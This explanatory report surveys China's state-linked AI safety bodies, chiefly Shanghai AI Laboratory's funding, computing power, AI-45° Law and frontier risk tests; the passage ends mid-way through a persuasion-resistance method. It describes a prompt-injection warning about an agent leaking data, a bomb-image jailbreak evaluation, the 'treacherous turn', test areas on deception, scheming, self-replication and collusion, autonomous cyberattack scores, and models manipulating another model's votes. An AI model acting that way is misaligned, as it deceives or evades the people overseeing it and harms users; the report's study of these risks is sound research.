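# China's state-linked AI safety research institutions and their resources

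## What counts as state-linked and what counts as safety in China

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour its makers did not intend. Several governments have set up a dedicated institute for this work. In China, it is done by state-backed laboratories, institutes under ministries, university groups and a coordinating association, most of which also build AI or promote the industry. Estimates of how much safety research the Chinese state supports therefore depend heavily on which organisations count as state-linked and which work counts as safety.

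### One word for safety and security

The Mandarin word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of government-linked Chinese bodies, has to explain case by case which meaning applies. Chinese documents often use the word in both senses at once, and it covers topics that an English-speaking safety researcher would not group together.

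AI safety in China includes political censorship. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, released standards for generative AI, effective 1 November 2025. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, reviewed them that July. The standards require developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", the first of which is violating "core socialist values", for example by undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, classifies advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models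 from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek gave stock statements about government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some and praised state initiatives. One question to three models is only anecdotal evidence, but the results are consistent with the sample questions, under which evasive answers count as safe.

*Anquan* also means protection against hacking. In mid-March 2026 CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned users of OpenClaw about hidden instructions on web pages that trick it into leaking data. OpenClaw is an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks on its user's behalf. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title plays on the software's name and uses *anquan* for "safe". The ministry worried that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Both warnings appear in *AI Safety in China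 #26*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety.

The same word also covers the fear that people could lose control of AI. In 2021 Huang Tiejun, dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, published a paper with colleagues on how very capable systems might escape human control. Its English title is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, though most English-speaking researchers would have written "safety" instead of "security". By 10 September 2026 China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control, along with risks involving AI and biology, according to that day's headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

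Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy whom Elmgren and Guest cite, finds that the party's stock phrase about AI being "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has historically referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes "content security", meaning control over what models put out, as the regulators' immediate priority in their rules of 2021 to 2023, and the conversation as widening to catastrophic risks by 2023. Top-level documents rarely make clear which meaning of safety matters most to officials. When party leaders called in July 2024 for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", they did not specify which risks they meant, and the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

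Colville thinks Western observers see more agreement than there is. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety that resembles promises by Western developers, and Singer read it as a sign of real consensus on catastrophic risk. Colville notes that ten of the 17 also had input into the political-content standards. That is good evidence that the signatories' *anquan* includes censorship, but weaker evidence that it includes nothing else, since Chinese scientists have plainly written about loss of control under the same word. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges loss of control but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term.

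The amount of safety work counted in China depends on how safety is defined. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put Chinese output at nearly 15 technical papers a month on *frontier* AI safety over the six months to May 2024, a category it keeps separate from toxicity, bias and content security. Including those topics would raise the count without adding any papers on severe risks. The definition also affects counts of safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). OpenCompass, a testing platform run by Shanghai AI Laboratory, listed six when Elmgren and Guest looked in October 2024. Judging by their descriptions, the six cover toxic language, social bias, common misconceptions, resistance to hostile inputs and, in one thinly documented case, ethics. None would count under a definition limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

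FlagEval, BAAI's platform, is harder to classify because its "Safety and values" category mixes different meanings of safety. It tests whether a model generates content "harmful to the national image" or content that someone could use in a cyberattack. In October 2024, FlagEval had no test for a model's ability to escape human control.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier risks* are the severe harms these models could cause by helping with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or through loss of control. For example, a chatbot might coach a novice through the synthesis of a poison. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself to servers that its developer does not run.

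*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when no one is checking. Huang, Gao and their co-authors give the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, which would satisfy the wording of the goal but not its intent. They also discuss the "treacherous turn", the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that a system might do as people wish only until they can no longer disable it. If that can happen, good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of alignment.

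An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one test that Elmgren and Guest review, researchers asked models that read both text and images how to make a bomb, attaching either a picture of a bomb or an unrelated picture. The models were more likely to give instructions when shown the bomb. Evaluations can also be a service to industry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry, opened registration in 2026 for companies that want a safety/security assessment. Elmgren and Guest suspect that firms take part largely because a good score helps to sell the product, so high participation may not reflect a strong interest in safety.

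An *AI safety institute* (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and works to reduce risks from advanced AI. Britain announced its own in November 2023, and Singer and colleagues put its budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. It planned early on to test whether AI models make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Britain has since renamed it the AI *Security* Institute, but the change would not show in Mandarin, which uses the same word for "safety" and "security". Elmgren and Guest divide the work of the British institute and its American counterpart into technical research (including evaluations), standards and cooperation, and they searched for Chinese bodies that do at least one of these.

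### The government organs behind the institutions

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees CAICT and guides the main AI industry alliance. The Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) helps fund BAAI, and in 2021 it published ethical norms for AI that call for keeping the technology under human control at all times. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the CAC to be the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is also the main online censorship office, and companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public, so if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the order would probably come from the CAC. Municipal governments, above all Beijing and Shanghai, fund large laboratories in their cities and in 2024 also set up bodies with "AI safety" in the name. The National Development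 and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has recently taken a larger part in AI governance.

### Four kinds of state link

A *state-linked institution* is a body that a Chinese government organ founded, funds or supervises, or whose leaders it appoints. The definition covers any legal form because these bodies vary so much. Elmgren and Guest note that Chinese universities and companies are often closer to the government than their counterparts elsewhere. A definition based on influence alone would therefore include nearly all of the country's AI research, and founding, funding, supervision and appointments are easier to check. This definition excludes private developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, although they need the CAC's approval for their products. Elmgren and Guest used a narrower definition, which left out most academic groups, as well as bodies that only hand out grants,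 such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which has some programmes relevant to AI safety.

The *ministry institute*, CAICT, has the most direct tie to the state. It sits inside the industry ministry and has tested AI systems for outside clients since 2018. The ministry presumably chooses CAICT's head and covers its core costs, but the appointment procedure and the ministry's share of CAICT's income remain unconfirmed. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private companies and universities, so the ministry's reach extends beyond the institute.

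A *new-type R&D institution* is a research body with public backing but freer rules on pay, hiring and outside income than a university or ministry institute. City governments have favoured this model for AI. BAAI is funded by the Beijing municipal government and the science ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city presented at its annual World AI Conference in 2020, is funded by the Shanghai government and perhaps also by national funds. Some unofficial sources call it a national laboratory, but Elmgren and Guest could not confirm that status. It is also unconfirmed who formally appoints the heads of either institution. The Shanghai laboratory's leaders have come from business. Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, ran it until his death in late 2023, and Zhou Bowen, for many years a researcher at IBM, had taken over by mid-2024. Peng Cheng Lab has similar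 support, from Shenzhen and Guangdong province, but differs from the other two in its close links to the Chinese military.

The party exerts control over a *public university* through personnel. Singer and colleagues explain that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. Public funding and research grants provide the money. The important university for AI safety is Tsinghua University in Beijing, home of the Institute for AI International Governance, whose head, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Tsinghua's professors have more freedom than these ties may suggest. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" by AI if it did nothing. A Tsinghua paper is therefore the work of a state-linked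 institution but not a statement of government policy.

The *association without weight of its own* is the loosest form. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of institutions of the other kinds that presents itself as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as lacking dedicated staff and its own budget, so its members must supply both people and money. Its leading figures hold their main posts at those member institutions, and who selected them is unconfirmed. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs it. An August 2025 note to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* goes further, calling CnAISDA China's official counterpart. CnAISDA still has much more official standing than capacity.

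TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, doesn't fit neatly into any of these forms. Elmgren and Guest place it within the national standards body, while the Carnegie Endowment places it under the CAC. Both are probably right, with Elmgren and Guest describing where the committee formally sits and Carnegie describing who directs it.

The table lists the main institutions and is based largely on work by Elmgren and Guest and by Singer and colleagues. BAAI marked its third anniversary in November 2021, which implies it was founded in 2018.

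| Institution | Founded | Sponsor | Main mission | Place of safety within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai municipal government; national funds possible | Original AI research and support for China's AI industry | A substantial research line, but not the stated focus |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Beijing municipal government and science ministry | Large AI models, research and conferences | Some technical work; a bigger role as host of safety dialogues |
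| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | 2025 | Member institutions, with government backing | Speaking for China in international AI discussions; advice to government | Central, alongside development; no research staff of its own |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Unconfirmed; testing AI since 2018 | Industry ministry | Policy research and testing for the technology sector | One line of testing, from bias and public morality to some signs of loss of control |
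| TC260 | Unconfirmed | National standards body, under the CAC's direction | Cybersecurity standards | One part of a broad portfolio |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | 2024 | Beijing municipality | Safety evaluation and governance of AI | Central |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Unconfirmed | Tsinghua University | Policy research and international dialogue | A recurring theme, in policy rather than technical work |

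## Shanghai AI Laboratory: legal status, funding and computing power

Shanghai AI Laboratory began as a city project. Gong Zheng, then acting mayor, unveiled it on 11 July 2020 at the close of that year's World AI Conference (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). Participants at the ceremony also signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, including eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects. The setting suggests that the city saw the laboratory as part of building an AI industry, though that sum was not the laboratory's endowment.

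### Legal status and sponsors

The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute" in what appears to be its own employer profile, China University Jobs' *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*. "New-type" is a status in Chinese science policy, and an institute with that status may register as a public institution, a non-profit or a company. It is unconfirmed which of these the laboratory chose. Knowing its legal form would help clarify what it has to disclose.

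The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, the city's research department, has registered 36 new-type institutions and has rules for reviewing their performance. Under its funding model for new research bodies, the commission gives stable support for three to five years, and an institution can spend its budget on anything not on a "negative list" of forbidden uses. The laboratory may well have such an arrangement, but it is unconfirmed whether it is among the 36.

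Evidence for the laboratory's university sponsors is thin. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an unsigned web page about the laboratory, names Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and SenseTime as founding partners but cites no source. The SenseTime link is plausible because the company's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, ran the laboratory until 2023, and one of the laboratory's current investigators, Conghui He, lists SenseTime team awards from 2021 and 2023 on OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* page. No comparable evidence has turned up that either university was a founder.

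LabIndex also credits the laboratory with the work of the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, which does have close ties to Fudan. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026), the academy works with 43 Fudan research teams and has its own staff, whose average age is 33. The academy appears to be a separate institution, so its people and computers should not be counted in the laboratory's totals without better evidence.

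### Is it also Pujiang Laboratory?

LabIndex lists the laboratory's official name as Pujiang Laboratory and classifies it as a national laboratory, the top tier of China's state research system. The domain of He's e-mail address is pjlab.org.cn, in which "pj" presumably stands for Pujiang. This supports a connection with the name, but doesn't confirm that it is the official one or that the laboratory has national rank. Pujiang is also a common name in Shanghai, used for example by the city's annual innovation forum.

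The Science and Technology Commission's account of its own work gives a better clue to the laboratory's rank. The commission counts three national laboratories in Shanghai, without naming them, and credits national laboratories with leading new alliances in brain-computer interfaces, original drugs and "scientific intelligence", meaning AI for scientific research. In September 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and more than ten other institutions launched a "Scientific Intelligence Strategic Technology Alliance", according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Shanghai Science and Technology Intelligence Alliance* (2025). If both accounts describe the same alliance, the laboratory is probably one of the three, but it would take an official list to settle the question.

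National laboratories in Shanghai receive what the commission calls local matching funds, which implies that a larger share comes from elsewhere, presumably the central government. Their full budgets would therefore not appear in the city's accounts. The laboratories also have wide control over how they spend the money.

### Zhou Bowen

Zhou Bowen has headed the laboratory since July 2024. He was previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then director of AI research at JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, according to the *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a German think tank on China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, still described Zhou as its head in 2026 and notes that he also chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. LabIndex instead names Yu Qiao as director. Yu may hold a lower post with a similar title, or the LabIndex page may be out of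 date, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the page's other claims.

Zhou wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and to put strong safeguards on frontier models. In his inaugural speech at the 2024 World AI Conference, he called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety research. MERICS reports that he compared AGI to nuclear fusion and described safety as a global public good. It is unknown whether he has shifted his own laboratory's budget toward safety research.

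### The unsourced budget figure

LabIndex estimates the laboratory's annual budget at 5–8 billion yuan ($700 million to $1.1 billion). Its page cites no source, and attempts to trace the figure to a primary document have failed. Shanghai's public budgets provide a rough check on the estimate.

The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality's 2026 departmental budget (*上海市2026年市级部门预算*) totals 7.58 billion yuan. It covers the commission and 26 subordinate units, which do not include the laboratory. LabIndex's range would equal 66% to 106% of that total, so the commission cannot plausibly be the main funder at that level. It could still be a contributor, since about 4 billion yuan is in three large research lines with no recipients listed in the budget tables.

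The city as a whole has more to spend. Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's notes on the 2026 draft budget, *关于上海市2026年市级一般公共预算（草案）的说明*, put municipal science spending at 38.06 billion yuan, up 18%. Basic research accounts for 13.64 billion yuan of this, up 54.3%, or about 4.8 billion yuan. The bureau attributes the rise partly to research funds for "national laboratories" and other high-level institutions, again without naming Shanghai AI Laboratory. A budget of 5–8 billion yuan for the laboratory would equal 37% to 59% of the city's basic research spending. Shanghai could afford that only by heavily favouring one institution, although central government money would make the figure easier to reach.

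LabIndex also claims that the Shanghai AI Pilot Fund heavily subsidises the laboratory, but this fits poorly with what officials have announced about the fund. According to City News Service's *Shanghai boosts AI corporate development with additional funds*, the city plans to use the 22.5-billion-yuan fund to meet companies' financing needs. Such a fund would normally buy stakes in businesses rather than cover a research laboratory's yearly expenses, such as salaries and electricity. It might still support the laboratory indirectly, for example by investing in companies that supply it with computing power.

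The grants offered in the laboratory's name are tiny by comparison. In April 2025 the laboratory and the science commission invited applications for basic research on large AI models in *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). The topics included robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep evolving after training. For each of these topics, the call offered at most two grants, each worth 500,000 yuan in its first phase. A hundred such grants would total 50 million yuan, or 1% of LabIndex's lower estimate. The money would go to the successful applicants, so the grants are evidence of the laboratory's influence over research in the city more than of its income.

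The figure of 5–8 billion yuan could still be correct, but most of the money would have to come from the central government, a large undisclosed share of the city's research budget, or both. Until a primary source is found, the figure should not be used to estimate safety spending.

### Computing power

LabIndex's other headline figure is for a dedicated cluster in Shanghai's Lingang area with more than 30,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. This figure has no traceable source either. It also leaves out the type of chip, which matters because the fastest accelerators do many times the work of older ones.

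LabIndex's number may include some or all of SenseTime's chips. LabIndex notes that the laboratory uses SenseTime's infrastructure for large training runs. The company has its own AI computing centre in Lingang, which the Science and Technology Commission describes as the first in the country to earn a top "5A" certificate for computing performance. If the number does include SenseTime's chips, the laboratory might have access to a great deal of computing power but own much less, and its access would depend on demand from SenseTime's other customers.

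In March 2026, the laboratory and its partners launched a shared computing platform, which made ownership of the computing power harder to define. GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026) describes a system that schedules computing jobs centrally for original research. Chips on such a platform may belong to several organisations, so counting all of them would overstate how many the laboratory controls.

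The laboratory's models don't show how much computing power it has. On 4 February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, an open-weight model for scientific work. The model has one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Training it may not have required a huge cluster, because it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. It has 512 "experts", or sub-networks, and activates eight of them for a given problem. These eight have about 22 billion parameters in total, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

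By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. For Intern-S1-Pro, that is roughly 130 billion operations per token. If, for illustration, the laboratory trained the model on 10 trillion tokens with accelerators that each sustained 100 trillion operations per second, 1,000 accelerators would take about five months and 30,000 would take about five days. The real values could differ a lot, and failed runs and experiments add to the total. Still, a laboratory with far fewer than 30,000 accelerators could have produced this model.

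### Staff, and the split between capability and safety

No reliable headcount has been found, but recruitment notices show the range of the laboratory's work. In June 2025 it was hiring researchers in large models, embodied intelligence (AI for robots), trustworthy AI, AI for science, and AI systems and data, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025). The spring campaign had a similar list and offered full-time jobs to that year's graduates, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI lab launches 2025 spring campus recruitment* (2025). Trustworthy AI was one of five research fields in the summer notice, but its share of the staff is unknown. The other four fields mainly serve to make AI more capable or more useful.

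The best-known product of that capability work is the Intern family, which includes the InternLM language models and InternVL, a model that handles images as well as text. Intern-S1-Pro extends the family to scientific problems, and the laboratory claims it is the largest open-source science model in the world. To support such models, the laboratory released a database of scientific material prepared for AI training along with the shared computing platform, and the 2025 alliance is meant to put theoretical results into practical use. The laboratory's work on software for Chinese-made chips has not been verified, so the share of staff and computing time it takes up is also unknown.

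ChinaTalk reports that the laboratory has a dedicated Safety and Trustworthy AI programme and accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. No large state-backed institution focuses primarily on safety, but the newsletter describes the laboratory as the closest to doing so. Safety researchers at such institutions have to compete with everyone else there for resources.

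The one-in-ten figure is the laboratory's share of China's frontier safety papers. It does not measure how much of the laboratory's own work concerns safety. A small team could reach that share because the national total is small. A tenth of Concordia AI's count for early 2024 would be about three papers every two months, though national output may have grown since.

Computing power is even harder to infer from publications. Testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one, so a productive evaluation team might need only a small part of the laboratory's chips. Safety researchers who retrain large models would need more. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can count as both capability and safety research, so its classification would depend on the laboratory's own accounting rules.

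### The missing numbers

Some of the missing figures may already be public. We have not checked the laboratory's website, its procurement notices or the hardware statements in its technical papers, which are the most likely places to find a chip count. The table lists the main gaps and the documents that could fill them.

| Missing information | Document that would supply it |
|---|---|
| Legal form and official name | The laboratory's registration certificate |
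| Rank as a national laboratory | An official list of national laboratories, or the founding decision |
| Annual income and spending, by funder | Audited accounts, or a city budget that names recipients, together with the central government's grant decision |
| Number of staff | An annual report, or the file for the city's performance review if the laboratory is registered as a new-type institution |
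| Number, type and ownership of chips | Procurement notices, and the laboratory's contracts with SenseTime and the partners in the shared platform |
| Computing power used to train the Intern models | Technical reports that state the chip type, training hours and number of tokens |
| Staff, money and computing time for the Safety and Trustworthy AI programme | An internal budget by programme, with a staff list and records of computing use |

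## Shanghai AI Laboratory: risk tests and alignment research

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, complained in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's official magazine, that companies in China build AI models first and add safeguards later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). His laboratory has worked on an alternative since 2024. It has published a principle for how safety should keep pace with capability, a framework for managing severe risks, two rounds of tests on leading models, and several methods for training safer models.

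### The AI-45° Law

Zhou first presented the "AI-45° Law" at the 2024 World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). That December, Zhou and three co-authors set it out in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Despite its name, the law is a recommendation about how AI should develop. The paper's diagram plots safety against capability, and a 45° line marks the ideal path, on which every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety.

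Yang and colleagues place today's AI far below that line and call it "crippled", meaning powerful but fragile. They blame a habit of fixing weaknesses only after a model exists, and they think the fixes are patchy. For example, testers posing as attackers miss some weaknesses, and people can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

The law allows some departure from the line. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the law, treats temporary dips below the line as tolerable but warns that persistent ones raise the risk of catastrophic misalignment. In this view, staying above the line may also hold back innovation unnecessarily. Neither paper specifies how deep or long a dip can be before it becomes dangerous.

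The lower right of the diagram, where capability is high and safety is low, holds the "red lines". Yang and colleagues take these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. An AI system crosses one if it copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. An earlier "yellow line" serves as a warning. Models below it need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter safeguards.

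The main problem with the law is measurement. Yang and colleagues propose no unit for either axis, and without units a 45° line has no fixed meaning. If capability is a model's score on a science exam marked out of 100, and safety is the percentage of dangerous requests it refuses, a new version that gains 10 points on each moves at exactly 45°. Marking the same exam out of 200 would double the capability gain to 20 points and lower the angle to about 27°, though the model would be no less safe. The choice of tests matters just as much, because a model could refuse nearly every dangerous request and still deceive its testers, and a single safety score might hide that.

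The law is also unclear about whether safety and capability must improve at equal rates or be at equal levels. If *C* is capability and *S* is safety, equal rates mean d*S*/d*C* = 1, while being on the line means *S* = *C*. A model that starts 30 points behind on safety and then improves equally on both stays 30 points behind. Yang and colleagues ask for equal rates of improvement but locate the danger by a model's position relative to the line. Their yellow line is also defined inconsistently, since it depends on both axes in the diagram but only on capability in the text.

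Yang and colleagues do offer a way of classifying safety methods, the three-layer "Causal Ladder". The first layer, approximate alignment, includes training a model on examples of good answers. The second covers methods that let people intervene, such as learning from human feedback and inspecting a model's internal workings. The third is for systems that can reflect on their own choices and consider what would have happened if they had chosen differently. They combine the ladder with five levels of trustworthiness, from perception up to collaboration with people and other AI systems. They put OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on the second level and most other models of the time on the first. Zhou proposed another five-level scale at the 2025 World AI Conference. A level-four system on that scale would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective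 capabilities". Such scales can rank systems roughly, but engineers could not use them to tell whether a new model had fallen below the line.

At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, nonetheless praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The laboratory made more concrete proposals in the risk framework it released that week.

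### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI, but as a co-author it is not neutral. The framework is a guideline for companies and institutes that develop general-purpose models, and it covers how to identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate a model, reduce the risks, and assign responsibility for these steps.

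AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's web page on the project, sorts risks into four domains. *Misuse* comes from people with harmful intentions, and *loss of control* from a model's tendency to undermine human control. *Accidents* come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure. *Systemic risks* arise when widely used AI fits badly with existing institutions. The laboratory tests for these risks in seven areas:

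- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research, in which AI systems help to develop AI while pursuing aims of their own
- self-replication
- collusion, in which several AI agents commit fraud together

Accidents in infrastructure have no test area of their own.

The first report to apply the framework, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), analyses each risk through three factors: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can find mistakes in a biology experiment poses less risk in a supervised university laboratory than in a public chatbot that people can use anonymously.

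Yellow and red lines then divide the results into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory and Concordia AI set these lines themselves, so a finding that no model has crossed a red line depends partly on where they drew it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, notes a lack of stable scientific consensus, which means there is no accepted set of thresholds they could have adopted. In 2024, Yang and colleagues called for a scientific consensus on where the warning lines should lie. Without one, two competent teams could give the same model different colour ratings.

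The framework also lacks a binding consequence. Most such frameworks are corporate policies for managing the risks of a company's own models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies had published one by late 2025, and these typically include commitments to pause. Such commitments can be weak, but outsiders can at least check whether the company kept them. The laboratory instead wrote advice for developers in general, and it is unconfirmed whether it has committed to following that advice for its own Intern models.

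That question became more pressing when the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro in February 2026. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so "suspending deployment" would achieve little, and any useful test has to come before the release. The laboratory's updated risk report appeared eleven days after the release and covered none of the laboratory's own models. Testing had ended on 31 January, which explains why the report left out Intern-S1-Pro but not why it left out earlier Intern models. The laboratory may have tested its models privately, but it has not shown that its framework could stop one of its releases.

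The framework's influence abroad is also uncertain. Zhou's page on the Tsinghua University website, which lists the first report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted the framework but names none of them.

### The 2026 tests

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), dated 15 February 2026, is the newest edition found. Its 21 authors include Zhou. It lists 13 models, eight from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and five from American companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few of the experiments use all 13.

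Version 1.5 updates five of the seven areas. It has no new results on collusion or on biological and chemical weapons, although the latter are among the most severe risks in the framework. The 2025 edition placed all the models it tested, 18 according to Concordia AI, in the green and yellow zones. Version 1.5 assigns no green, yellow or red ratings. Liu and colleagues conclude that current risks are "manageable", which leaves open whether any of the newer models crossed a yellow line.

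### Cyberattacks: from test score to risk rating

The cyberattack tests show how the laboratory turns a score into a judgement about risk. Liu and colleagues ran ten models on PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets. Each model controlled an agent with ordinary hacking tools in an isolated environment and had up to five attempts at each target. The targets fall into four groups, and the total score is a weighted sum of the group scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total.

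| Type of target | Number of targets | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with a known flaw | 17 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.118 |
| Several machines, some of them usually secure | 7 | 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.111 |
| A chain of machines to break into one after another | 5 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.040 |
| A machine behind an up-to-date firewall | 3 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.067 |

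The contributions add up to 0.336, and the published total is 0.335. GPT-5.2 came second with 0.280, and the other eight models scored between 0.012 and 0.190. If every target counted equally, Claude's score would be about 0.45, because it did best on the largest group. The weights favour harder and more realistic attacks, which is reasonable, but this lowers the total.

Liu and colleagues describe each target as all-or-nothing, but some scores, such as 0.133, don't match any number of successes out of five, so they evidently gave partial credit on some targets. More seriously, they write that no model got past any of the firewalls, while their results table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 each, or one success in three. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27. They also name ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 have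 lower scores. These discrepancies may be left over from an earlier draft, but the one about firewalls matters because whether AI can defeat a modern firewall is one of the most important things such a test could establish.

None of the ten models completed the hardest chain of attacks. Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but could not use it to reach the next. Liu and colleagues conclude that the risk of sophisticated autonomous cyberattacks "remain[s] low at the current capability stage". This seems to imply a green rating, but they give no cut-off for the total score, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.40 or 0.60 would have moved a model into the yellow zone.

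The February result also applies only to models available in January 2026. In August, Concordia AI announced that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is a good reason not to extend the February result to later models, though it does not contradict that result, because the platform is separate from the laboratory's reports.

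Another weakness is that the test material is public. PACEbench uses known software flaws from public collections, and a second cyber test uses CyBench, a public set of security puzzles. Models may have seen solutions in their training data, which would inflate their scores. Liu and colleagues note that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than their testers did, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmark scores are only a proxy for how much a model would help a human attacker.

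The report also includes a defence against such attacks. One AI agent breaks into a system and describes how, and a second agent repairs the flaw. The team then checks that the attack no longer works and that the service still runs. After five rounds, the defender succeeded in 90% of cases. When the agents cooperated instead of competing, up to 60% of their repairs broke the service, compared with none in the competitive version. The method could help secure software against AI-assisted hackers, but it does not make a model itself safer to release.

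### Persuasion, and training a model to resist it

For the persuasion tests, Liu and colleagues had ten models try to change the opinions of another AI model. The ten models succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a second experiment, the models tried to manipulate how the other model voted. Success rates ranged from 65% for GPT-5.2 to 94% for ByteDance's Doubao.

These rates probably overstate how well the same models would persuade people. Liu and colleagues think AI models are unusually easy to sway because their training rewards them for pleasing users. The 2025 edition included human participants, who discussed nine controversial topics with AI models. It found that more capable models were generally more persuasive, which is better evidence of a risk to the public.

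The team then trained two models to resist persuasion. The method is the best-documented piece of alignment work in the report, and it has two stages:

1. **Learning from examples.** The team collected 9,566 records of human behaviour and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to add step-by-step reasoning and an analysis of each person's personality. The models learned from these how different kinds of people turn down an argument.
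2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model then debated a persuader and received a reward for each response. Training made highly rewarded responses more likely.

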